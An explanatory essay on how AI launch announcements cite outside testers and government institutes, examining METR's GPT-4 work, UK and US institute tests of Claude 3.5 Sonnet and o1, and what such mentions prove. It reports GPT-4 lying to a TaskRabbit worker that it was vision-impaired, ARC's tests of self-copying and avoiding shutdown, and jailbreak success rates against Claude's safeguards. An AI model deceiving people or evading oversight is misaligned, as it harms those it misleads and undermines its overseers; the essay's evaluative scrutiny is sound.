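# How AI launch announcements cite outside testers and government institutes

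## What launch documents say about outside testing

Companies that build large AI models test each new one for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before they release it. Since 2023, several have also let outside bodies run tests and have announced this at launch. Some of these bodies are government institutes in Britain and the United States, and others are private groups.

In June 2026, for instance, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a technical document that also covered Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model. In it, Anthropic concluded that the model remained well below its own engineers at AI research and development, then wrote, "External testing from AI safety researchers at METR was consistent with this conclusion." METR is a US nonprofit that measures what AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, can do.

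The sentence does not establish that independent experts checked the model and found it safe, though a hurried reader could take it that way. It concerns one risk among several, and Anthropic chose the word "consistent." A result can be consistent with a conclusion without proving it. The sentence also omits how long METR had and what result would have led METR to disagree.

### Where the mentions appear

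Launch material consists of the announcement, system card, and promotional posts and interviews that a company publishes when it releases a model. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a long technical document in which the developer reports tests, risks and safeguards. A mention is any statement in this material that an outside body tested or reviewed the model.

The amount of detail about outside testing depends a good deal on where it is mentioned. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, makes seven points about the launch, including that Astra resists jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) better than its predecessor did. OpenAI bases this claim partly on "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" but names no outside tester. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with almost the same seven points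 but later names Gray Swan, a developer of automated attack tools. Gray Swan worked with OpenAI on a different weakness, malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Cards can also change after the launch. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its own alignment results that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Launch documents now regularly cover outside testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has headings for it in the risk assessment overview and under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, and harmful manipulation. Anthropic put a section on external testing near the front of the card for Claude Opus 5. Other mentions appear in news coverage. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic product head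 Dianne Penn described internal evaluations, internal red-teaming (attacks by people playing the adversary) and external adversarial testing of Fable 5.

### The main testers

The British government runs and funds the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from the institute's first year or so of testing, listed four priorities: misuse in chemistry, biology and hacking; effects on society, such as manipulation; AI agents' ability to act in ways that limit human oversight; and the strength of developers' safeguards.

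Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI is federally funded and belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. It mainly tests abilities that affect national security, such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons.

METR began as ARC Evals, part of a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center. Its best-known measure is the time horizon. A model with a four-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. METR relies on donations, refuses money from AI companies, and cannot accept gifts from employees of the leading ones, but it does use large amounts of free model access from the companies. UK AISI is among its funders, so the two are not entirely separate when a launch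 document names both.

Apollo Research is a private group founded in London in 2023 with philanthropic grants. It tests models for deception and related behaviour, including sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

SecureBio, a US nonprofit that relies largely on grants, works on preventing engineered pandemics. It tests how much a model knows about hands-on virology and whether the model refuses dangerous biological requests. SecureBio is also named in connection with tests it did not run. In its *AI Safety Index*, a comparison of developers' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, lists Anthropic's evaluations of biological risk. The institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that these include virology tasks Anthropic developed with SecureBio. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, so they are self-testing even though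 SecureBio helped write them.

In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remained about the science and the evaluators' independence.

### Four things a mention can convey

A mention of outside testing can convey any of these, and each claims more than the one above it:

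1. A test took place.
2. The test had a particular result.
3. The result supports the developer's claim about safety.
4. The tester approves of the release.

In its sentence about METR, Anthropic says that a test took place and that it supported a claim, but doesn't give the result. Other mentions of outside testing do give results, some of them unflattering. Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak in Fable 5, meaning a single method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of this testing had produced no universal jailbreak, but that UK AISI had made progress towards one.

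A result can also count against the developer. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio found that this OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best performers refuse over 90%. SecureBio also thanked OpenAI in the report for the chance to test. Such thanks are ordinary courtesy and don't imply approval.

A test result needs an argument to support a safety claim. Suppose a model fails all twenty hacking tasks a tester sets, and the developer concludes that the model cannot help a real attacker. That follows only if the tasks resemble real attacks, the tester brought out the model's full abilities, and the public receives the same model. Some developers write out such an argument in full as a safety case. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) write in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that a safety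 case should show convincingly, with evidence, that the risk of harm is within an acceptable bound. They reviewed Google DeepMind's reasoning, which is different from testing a model, but launch material could describe either as external review.

The terms assurance, audit and endorsement go with the last two items on the list, which are the stronger claims. Assurance is justified confidence in a specific claim, given by someone who has checked it. A tester gives assurance when it says, on grounds it can defend, that its result supports the claim. An audit is an examination against stated criteria by a body that has the access, independence and duty to report needed for its conclusion. Audits are one way to produce assurance, but a test alone is not an audit. METR, for example, has said that it audited nothing in its early work. Endorsement is a statement or impression that an outside body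 approves of the model or its release.

A launch document can give an impression of endorsement without making a false statement. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in December that it worked with Apollo Research and other outside experts to test its models, "including Gemini 3, our most intelligent and secure model to date". The judgement that Gemini 3 was the most secure is Google DeepMind's, but a reader may attribute it to the testers because they are mentioned in the same sentence. UK AISI wrote in its early post that the science was too young for evaluations to serve as "certification", meaning confident assurance that a system is safe. It still considered them valuable as an independent check on companies' claims and as a source of fixes.

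### Six questions to ask of any mention

- Which version of the model did the tester examine?
- How long did the tester have?
- What access and information did the tester have?
- What question was the test meant to answer?
- Who could edit or block the tester's report?
- Could the result have changed the launch?

It matters which version outsiders test, because a model keeps changing until its release, and sometimes afterwards. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints or snapshots. If a tester examines a checkpoint in March and the developer trains the model for another month, the released model may be more capable than the one tested, or refuse less. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) states that outside evaluators tested an early snapshot, and that the card's results come from the final checkpoint unless it says otherwise. Safeguards can also change late. UK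 AISI could not verify the final safeguard configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the last fixes worked.

Finding nothing in a long test is stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill than finding nothing in a short one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous skill. If it has the skill, a one-week test has a 30% chance of revealing it and a two-month test has a 90% chance. If it lacks the skill, neither test finds anything. The probability that the model has the skill falls to about 41% after a week without a find, and to about 9% after two months. These figures are invented, but the result holds for any figures that give the longer test a better chance of success. UK AISI's early post described automated tests that take a few days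 and leave low confidence that they have reached the limit of a model's abilities. It also described full attacks by human experts, which can take several weeks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets the top of its scale at more than 20 business days.

What a tester can learn from a model's failure depends on the tester's access. If a model declines to help with a dangerous experiment, a tester who can only send prompts and read answers may not learn whether the model was unable or unwilling. Testing a version that does not refuse would show which, and reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, might. Charnock and colleagues call access to prompts and answers "black-box", whether or not it includes the chain of thought. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view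 of the model's internal workings, and "white-box" access gives a full view and lets the tester retrain the model. They argue that deeper access lowers the risk of missing a dangerous ability but increases security risks and takes more staff time.

Access varies between testers, even at a single company. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving testers early checkpoints, selected internal results and models with fewer safeguards, and giving several organisations direct access to the chain of thought. The number of prompts allowed also matters, because a tester who can send only a few hundred a day will miss failures that occur once in ten thousand. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes one developer that still limits evaluators' use, but sets the limits higher than for ordinary customers.

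A test supports conclusions only about what it was designed to measure. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reported that UK AISI tested the model's alignment and how well people can monitor it, and that Apollo Research tested it for sandbagging. A reassuring result on sandbagging would not show whether the model can help make a virus. UK AISI found that a model's performance could vary greatly even between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area is poor evidence about the others.

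Control over the report matters because readers see only what is published. If eight of a tester's ten results favor the developer and the developer withholds the other two, the public sees eight good results out of eight. Testers often work under confidentiality agreements, and some contracts give the developer redaction rights, the power to remove non-public information from the tester's report. There are good reasons for such terms, since a report could expose trade secrets or teach attackers how to bypass a safeguard. But readers who do not know the terms cannot tell whether a problem goes unmentioned because the tester did not find it. SecureBio published its full technical report on GPT-5.6 Sol on its own website, where anyone can compare it with OpenAI's account.

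An outside test can inform the decision to release a model only if it happens before the release. In August 2025 a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune, in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), that the company's models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI". Google also told TIME, in a report quoted in *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*, that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the release. Both statements can be true, and a test after release can still lead to a fix.

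Early testing does not guarantee influence either, if the developer has already set a release date and would keep it whatever the tester found. Outsiders can sometimes change a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company began with a limited preview for a small group of partners because the US government asked it to. A government request carries more weight than a nonprofit's test score. For a score to have similar influence, the developer would probably have to commit before the test to delaying the release if the model got a specified result.

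## 2023 and 2024: GPT-4 and METR's statement that it had audited nothing

When OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, it wrote on the product page that it had worked with "over 50 experts for early feedback" in areas including AI safety and security, but did not name them in that passage. In its overview, the *GPT-4 System Card* reports a "preliminary" evaluation by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose testing team later became METR. ARC had examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and gather resources without human help. OpenAI wrote that "the current model" was "probably not yet capable" of this.

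In 2024 METR stated publicly that this work had not been an audit. Its reasons were mostly about the terms of the work, and OpenAI had published some of them in the system card a year earlier.

### How ARC tested GPT-4

OpenAI called self-copying a speculative risk. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview with Asterisk magazine, Beth Barnes, who led ARC's testing team, explained why ARC was looking for it. She said that most technologies do limited damage because a person has to decide when to use them, but an AI agent that sought power for itself would not need a person to make that decision. Her team looked for the easiest way for a model to take control, picked out the hardest steps and turned them into tasks.

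A language model only produces text, so ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that ran any code the model wrote and returned the output. The model could also reason in writing and delegate tasks to copies of itself. ARC investigated whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to disable. The tasks included phishing a particular person (for example, tricking them into giving up a password), installing another language model on a new server, and hiding traces of its actions.

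ARC had no good way to connect the model to the web, so a person acted as its browser and followed its instructions. Sometimes the model produced several options and a person chose the most promising. People also sometimes corrected a specific kind of mistake, such as an invented fact, to see whether the model would then succeed.

ARC made these corrections because it could not fine-tune GPT-4, which would have meant training it further on examples of a task. Fine-tuning can remove a recurring mistake or stop a model from declining work it can do. ARC instead tried to identify the mistakes that fine-tuning would have removed and fixed them by hand.

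GPT-4 still failed at the overall goal. Barnes said it could write a fairly detailed plan for a phishing campaign but got the order wrong, sending the email before it had built the fake website that the email linked to. The team had not found ways to make models much better at its tasks. The model failed even with human help, so the negative result is somewhat stronger than the system card alone would suggest.

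### The limits OpenAI printed

Twelve pages after the overview, OpenAI set out what was missing from the test:

- ARC had early access to several versions of GPT-4 but could not fine-tune them.
- ARC did not have access to the final version, the one that OpenAI released.
- ARC would need to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could make a "reliable judgement" about the released model's abilities in this area.

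ARC's lack of access to the final version was probably a more serious gap than the lack of fine-tuning. OpenAI disclosed that the released model could handle longer inputs and solve some problems better than the versions ARC tested, and that these improvements were relevant to factors that had limited those versions. ARC's manual corrections partly made up for the lack of fine-tuning, but it had no comparable way to make up for not having the final version.

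In the detailed section, OpenAI limited the finding to "the versions of GPT-4" that ARC evaluated, but in the overview it wrote "the current model," which most readers would take to mean the one they could now use. The words "preliminary" and "probably" are hedges, but neither word indicates that ARC tested a different version.

Still, OpenAI deserves credit for printing the test's limits. Anyone who read the whole card could learn that the test was not conclusive, and METR later quoted the passage to make the same point. OpenAI also described its wider expert red-teaming program, which included ARC's access, as "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks," and added in the acknowledgements that taking part "is not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI." Of the four things a mention can convey, OpenAI claimed that a test took place, gave its result, offered that result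 as weak support for a safety claim, and denied that the testers had approved the release.

### How journalists reported the test

Most of the press coverage sampled here focused on one incident, which OpenAI had included as an illustration. To get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs. The worker asked, apparently half joking, whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should invent an excuse. It then replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

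The Washington Times (2023) opened its March 15 story by reporting that OpenAI's tool seemed to have "successfully tricked someone into doing its bidding." The Telegraph also reported the story, in an article excerpted by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. Vice headlined its article *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be ‘Vision-Impaired’ Human*, but cautioned that some details were unclear because OpenAI had published only a broad outline. One of those details came out in June, when Asterisk asked Barnes how much help the model had received and Barnes described the human who did the browsing, so "hired" overstates what GPT-4 did by itself.

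Any reporter who looked could have found the limits of ARC's testing. The technology site Mezha.Media reported the day after the launch that ARC could not fine-tune the model and had not seen the final version. The Washington Times instead reported that OpenAI had revised the early version so that it no longer did things like teach people to make bombs. The final version did refuse such requests, but it was more capable than the early version in the areas ARC was testing. A reader could easily have assumed that the revisions had dealt with the trickery too.

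These stories probably made GPT-4 sound more dangerous than ARC had found it, because a model persuading a stranger to help it past one obstacle is more memorable than a model failing to set up a working copy of itself. The coverage shouldn't be blamed for giving readers false comfort.

Another, more reassuring misunderstanding was that outside testers already had authority over releases. ARC had no such authority over GPT-4. The Asterisk interviewer asked Barnes how the team would decide that a model was too dangerous and that it might tell the company not to release it. Barnes replied that they were still working out how this would work.

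### "Clarifying METR's Auditing Role"

The misunderstanding lasted into 2024. Stein-Perlman (2024) wrote in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* on May 24 that many people in AI safety thought METR had early access to the leading companies' models through ongoing relationships with them. By the end of that month, Barnes had posted *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* on METR's behalf. Filan (2024) introduced Barnes as METR's co-founder and head of research in a July podcast episode, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*.

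METR wrote in the post that it had never intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. It then named the models in question: "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude." METR described its work on both as research collaborations or informal pilots of what an audit might involve, and gave these reasons:

- It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with neither a right nor a responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.
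- No one formally expected the findings to inform decisions about release.
- It did not have the access needed for a proper evaluation. Here METR quoted the limits from OpenAI's system card.

Better access would have fixed only the last of these problems. If OpenAI had given ARC the final model, the ability to fine-tune it and six months to work, ARC could have reached a much firmer conclusion. But ARC still would have had no guaranteed right to publish a worrying conclusion, and OpenAI would have had no formal reason to wait for ARC to finish.

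The non-disclosure agreement also affects what the public can infer from a tester's silence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a test turns up something alarming. If the tester would certainly publish an alarming result but publishes nothing, the chance falls to zero. If the tester needs permission to publish and the company would refuse it, the chance stays at 10%. People who believed METR would speak up if it found something were treating the second situation as the first. Barnes discussed the GPT-4 work at length with Asterisk, so the agreement did not keep it entirely secret, but METR had no independent right to disclose its findings.

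METR's priority was the science of evaluation, which meant developing test procedures that a government, a company's own staff or another outside group could use, but it did not rule out becoming an auditor. It thought outside evaluators should have formal arrangements and guaranteed access. It acknowledged that it had no such arrangements yet, and was discussing the possibility with companies. Whether it expanded this work would depend partly on its own hiring and partly on outside factors, such as whether governments required companies to give access and whether they preferred to do the testing themselves. METR now lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments, and has published principles for working with companies.

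### The six questions applied to GPT-4

| Question | Answer for ARC's test |
|---|---|
| Which version did the tester examine? | Several early versions, but not the released one |
| How long did the tester have? | OpenAI's account of the test gives no duration |
| What access and information did it have? | It could run the model with its own tools and prompts, but could not fine-tune it |
| What was the test meant to answer? | Whether the model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown |
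| Who could edit or block the report? | ARC had no right to disclose findings outside the companies |
| Could the result have changed the launch? | No one formally expected it to |

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, but that date does not show when ARC started or how many days it worked. It is therefore hard to know how much effort went into the negative result.

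ARC's question was also narrow. Barnes defined the ability by assuming that nobody tries to stop the model. That is cautious, because a model that cannot copy itself without resistance should not manage it when people are working against it. But the result has little bearing on people misusing GPT-4. Other experts in OpenAI's program found, for example, that the model shortened some research related to unconventional weapons by several hours compared with ordinary search engines. A reader who saw only that outside experts had tested GPT-4 for safety would not know that their results varied so much from one risk to another.

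Together, the answers support the claim that early versions of GPT-4 failed at a demanding set of tasks despite some human help. They do not establish that the released model would have failed too, because OpenAI had improved it in relevant ways and ARC had not tested it.

### Who was to blame for the lack of audits?

METR's disclaimer soon came up in an argument over who was to blame for the lack of outside audits. In October 2024, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its self-imposed rules for managing catastrophic risks. In the online discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic complained that the company had missed a chance to commit to strong outside auditing. An Anthropic employee replied that no outside body seemed able to perform such an audit, and linked to METR's post as an example of a group that disclaimed the role. The employee added that Anthropic had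 committed to seeking outside feedback and was funding new evaluators, but that a third-party audit was not a real option for now.

The critic objected that this misread the post. METR had written that it was interested in the work but had lacked access. Anthropic could promise to share models before release, give better access and let METR publish its findings.

A reply on METR's behalf agreed with parts of both arguments. METR had limited staff and could not promise every leading company a thorough evaluation at short notice. It did not want to discourage competitors from entering the field, or to "accidentally safety-wash" companies by making them look safer than the evidence supported. According to the reply, METR had written its clarification to dispel the idea that it officially oversaw all the companies and would warn the public of anything really concerning.

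But METR thought that companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than its own capacity or expertise. Some useful checks needed little of its time, such as commenting on a company's proposed evaluation plan, going through a checklist of good practice, or placing an employee inside the company to observe. METR replied that it would be "pretty misleading" to conclude that Anthropic wanted more outside oversight but could not find anyone to do it.

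Both organisations had an interest in their own version, but METR's explanation fits the GPT-4 test better. The developer could have offered the final model, fine-tuning, permission to publish and a formal place in the release decision, even if some of these would have been inconvenient or risky. More staff at ARC would not have supplied any of them. Anthropic's point is stronger for the industry as a whole, because METR admitted that it could not have covered every company even with ideal terms.

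The reply also shows that mentioning an outside tester can mislead people unintentionally. Although ARC did real work, OpenAI described the limits of that work, and METR never called itself an auditor, people came to believe in an oversight arrangement that did not exist.

### The British institute's description of its role

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI, at an international summit in November 2023. As a government body, the institute has public authority and does not depend on a company's goodwill for its reputation. But in a statement of its approach published on February 9, 2024, the AI Safety Institute (2024) called itself an independent evaluator, "not a regulator," and described its work as a secondary check and "a supplementary layer of oversight."

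That is more than METR claimed, since METR denied providing meaningful oversight, but it is much less than approval. The institute wrote that its tests were not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety, and that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe.'" It gave companies feedback but did not guarantee its accuracy, and it took no responsibility for their decisions to release the models it had tested.

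The institute could not test every model, so it chose partly by estimating how likely each was to have harmful abilities, using clues such as the computing power used in training and how widely the model would be available. Selection was therefore more a sign that officials thought a model might be dangerous than a mark of quality, though a launch announcement can easily suggest otherwise.

The institute also limited what outsiders could learn. It kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the results, and it planned to publish only selected findings, with restrictions on commercial, sensitive and national security information. In its early work on misuse, it reported that users had broken a language model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting. It did not name the model, so the finding could inform policy but could not help a customer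 judge a particular product.

The institute also separated demonstrations from evaluations, a distinction that would have helped readers of the TaskRabbit story. At the summit it had presented work by METR in which an AI agent tried to steal a volunteer student's login details. The agent researched the student and drafted a convincing email in one attempt, but could not finish setting up an account to send it from. The institute explained that such demonstrations were meant to show a broad audience what current systems could do, and were not robust evaluations research. One episode can show that a behaviour is possible, but a tester needs repeated trials on a known version of the model to estimate how often it happens or whether the model can carry out a whole attack. The institute and its American counterpart began to report such trials publicly in late 2024.

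## Late 2024: The joint British and American government tests

On October 22, 2024, Anthropic released an upgraded version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model and announced that two government institutes, UK AISI and the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, now CAISI), had tested it before its release. The institutes published their findings four weeks later. It was the first time they had shared results from parallel tests of an unreleased model, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). In December they published a similar report on OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

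### What the companies wrote at launch

The launch post, Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), has one sentence about the institutes. It says that US AISI and the "UK Safety Institute" jointly tested the model before deployment as "part of our continued effort to partner with external experts." In the next sentence, Anthropic wrote that it had also evaluated the model for catastrophic risks and found that its ASL-2 Standard "remains appropriate for this model." ASL-2 is a set of precautions in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, one step below those for more dangerous models. The post presents this safety conclusion as Anthropic's and doesn't report what the institutes found.

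Anthropic's longer technical document, the *Model Card Addendum*, mentioned the institutes twice more and added that the company had worked with METR on an independent assessment. It gave no findings from METR or either institute.

OpenAI released o1 on December 5. Its system card (OpenAI, 2024) used the same phrase as Anthropic, "continued effort to partner with external experts," and also left "AI" out of the British institute's name. OpenAI probably borrowed Anthropic's sentence, or both companies worked from a shared text. But OpenAI's version was more informative because it said that the external evaluations were "not included in this report" and that the institutes had tested "a version of the o1 model," which hints that the public might be getting a different one.

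### What the models could do

Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with models already public, including GPT-4o and the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a new model is no better at hacking than one anyone can already use, its release probably adds little danger.

US AISI and UK AISI published short summaries of both evaluations, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The table gives the main scores from each, with the best comparison model's score in brackets.

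| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US AISI: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK AISI: "apprentice"-level hacking challenges | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US AISI: improving machine learning models | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK AISI: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. On the public hacking challenges, the upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of 40 and the best comparison model solved 14. The institutes' formula gives Sonnet's score a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a gap of one challenge could easily be due to chance. The o1 result is more interesting because it includes three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved.

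In the full technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave o1's score on the apprentice-level challenges as 46%, not 36%. One of these figures is presumably a mistake, but neither is higher than the best comparison model's score.

In biology, only US AISI published results. It gave the upgraded Sonnet multiple-choice questions about practical research, and the model scored well below human experts in every category except reading tables from scientific papers. When US AISI also gave it bioinformatics software, the model outscored the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The first result alone would have understated what the model could do in a laboratory with ordinary tools.

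### How easily the safeguards broke

The institutes' clearest findings were about Claude's safeguards. US AISI sent the model harmful requests about cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and other illegal activities, according to the institutes' joint technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). An automated grader scored each answer from 1, for no real help, to 5, for an exceptionally detailed and useful answer. Without a jailbreak, 98% of answers scored 1. With each of four jailbreaks, at least half scored 4 or 5. The jailbreaks were public or closely related to public ones, and US AISI had changed them little or not at all for this model.

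UK AISI tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an unmodified jailbreak it had written for the earlier version. On a public set of harmful requests, the model complied with 77.8% on the first try and with 97.8% at least once in five tries. Some jailbreaks make a model less capable and so less useful to an attacker, but this one only lowered accuracy on difficult science questions from 60.6% to 60.1%. A separate, simple attack on Claude working as an agent raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%.

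UK AISI concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious requests. Both institutes said this was consistent with earlier research on other companies' models, so the problem was not unique to Anthropic. The upgrade was not clearly better or worse than its predecessor. Over five tries, one public attack worked on 60.7% of requests to the new version and 35.7% of requests to the old one, while another attack worked less often on the new version.

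These results do not contradict Anthropic's ASL-2 judgement, which was that the model lacked the dangerous abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, not that its existing safeguards were strong. The institutes also tested only the safeguards built into the model, and a company has other ways to prevent misuse, such as suspending accounts. Most of UK AISI's scores measured whether the model complied, not whether its answer was correct. Still, the launch post gave no indication that the outside testers had broken the safeguards so easily.

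The institutes did not test o1's safeguards. The version they received lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release, so a jailbreak test would have revealed little about the finished product. Some outside evidence came from a public jailbreaking contest run by Gray Swan, where 5% to 6% of attempts succeeded, according to OpenAI. That figure is not comparable with the institutes' figures for Claude because it counts every attempt, including clumsy ones, while the institutes measured how many requests a known, effective attack could unlock.

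### What the institutes declined to conclude

In both summaries, US AISI and UK AISI called their findings "preliminary" and wrote that they had tested "in a limited time period with finite resources." They added that more time or money could have changed the conclusions.

The institutes went further in the technical reports, where they warned readers not to take the results as an indication of whether any system is "safe or appropriate for release." UK AISI had similarly said in February 2024 that it did not aim to designate any system as safe. The warning in the reports is the most important sentence for readers of launch announcements, but the institutes left it out of the summaries, which far more people probably read.

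The joint reports carry two narrow disclaimers of endorsement. One covers the comparisons between models, which US AISI and UK AISI did not intend "as an endorsement of any system's capabilities" or its suitability for a task. The other covers commercial products and equipment used to perform the tests. A company that wrote "tested by two governments" would not directly contradict either disclaimer, but its claim would be harder to reconcile with the sentence about release.

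Neither report gives the number of days the institutes had, but both explain how the short time affected the results. Users who have a model for months will probably get better performance from it and, in Claude's case, bypass its safeguards more thoroughly. A low hacking score from a short test is therefore weak evidence that a model is bad at hacking. The short time does not weaken the jailbreak findings in the same way, because an attack that works in the first week shows that the safeguard can fail. The jailbreak findings were therefore the best-supported in the Claude report, as well as the least flattering.

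The institutes described the Claude they tested as a pre-deployment version and warned that an updated one might give different results, although elsewhere in the report they equated it with the model Anthropic had released. The early version of o1 they tested often made mistakes when it called software tools or formatted its output. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, but warned that a version better at using tools might score higher on many tests. They made no claims about other versions of o1.

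In the web version of the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) disclosed that external red-teamers had used a near-final checkpoint, and that it had then improved how well the model followed formats and instructions. It decided that "prior frontier testing results" still applied. OpenAI may have been right, since it had not changed the base model. But, as with GPT-4, it had improved the model in much the same area that had held it back in the outside tests, so the released o1 may have been better at hacking or software engineering than the government scores suggest.

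### Four weeks with a mention and no findings

The Claude findings were published 28 days after the model's launch announcement, and the o1 findings 13 days after its announcement, on December 18. Until then, readers had only the companies' statements about the tests.

During the longer wait, at least one publication misreported the tests. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku* (2024), dated November 7, said that Anthropic had worked with the institutes on testing "to ensure Claude 3.5 Sonnet adheres to ASL-2 safety standards." The institutes had not tested the model against ASL-2, which is Anthropic's own standard. The writer seems to have merged two neighbouring sentences of the launch post. A single trade article does not show how most people understood the announcement, but the mistake is easy to make when one sentence mentions a test with no published result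 and the next sentence gives a result.

The institutes shared their initial findings with both companies before release, so Anthropic knew at least some of the results when it wrote the post. There were decent reasons to leave them out, since the institutes had not finished their report and a company summarising a government's unfinished work could easily have got it wrong or appeared to spin it. But Anthropic could have said, without revealing any results, that the findings were preliminary and that the institutes were not judging whether to release the model. Anthropic also updated the post on December 3 to revise the price of another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The institutes' findings had been public for two weeks by then, but Anthropic did not add them.

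After the report came out, some readers erred in the other direction. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, said the results showed "significant shortcomings" in both biology and safeguards. That is fair for the safeguards, but in biology the institute had measured an ability useful to medical researchers as well as attackers, and it had not judged the model unsafe.

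### METR's six days with o1-preview

A private tester had run into the limits of short access a few weeks before the Claude launch. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on September 12, 2024, together with a smaller model called o1-mini. In the system card, OpenAI (2024) gave METR's dates:

- August 26: METR received an early version of o1-preview.
- August 28: it received o1-mini.
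- September 3: it received o1-preview.
- September 9: its evaluation ended.

METR therefore had two weeks in total but only six days with o1-preview. For comparison, UK AISI wrote in its early post that it planned to spend one to two weeks on its "standard" tests, the middle of three levels, which it intended for "meaningful conclusions."

OpenAI reported that neither model did better on METR's tasks than the best public model at the time, the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it also reported that METR "could not confidently upper-bound the capabilities of the models" in the time it had, meaning that with more work the models might do better than they had in the tests.

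METR believed that its results underestimated the models, which reasoned and planned well but often failed in ways that looked fixable, such as misusing a tool. Their performance also rose substantially after METR made small changes to the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps. METR believed that only a small share of o1-preview's failures reflected fundamental limits.

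OpenAI rated both models as low risk for autonomy in the same card. It had run its own tests, so the rating did not depend on METR. METR's result also gave the rating little support, because showing that a model is not dangerously autonomous requires an upper bound on its abilities, and METR had found only a lower bound. OpenAI did print the caveat next to the score, so readers could see the score's limits.

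The same problem returned with the full o1 in December. METR tested an earlier checkpoint, which seemed to do worse than a public model when both used a basic scaffold. With an adapted scaffold, it beat the best public model's basic-scaffold score and performed about as well as people given two hours per attempt. OpenAI reported that METR still did not consider this a good upper bound, partly because around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious. For example, if a model fails 50 tasks out of 100 and 35 of those failures come from errors in using tools, fixing those errors could raise its score from 50 to as much as 85.

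More time would have helped METR find such fixes, as would knowing which formats o1 had learned to use for calling tools. OpenAI already had that information and could have shared it without extending the test.

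## 2025: One-week tests and early versions of the model

METR's six days with o1-preview were not unusual. In the 2025 launches below, outside testers had between one and three weeks, and most tested an earlier version of the model than the public received.

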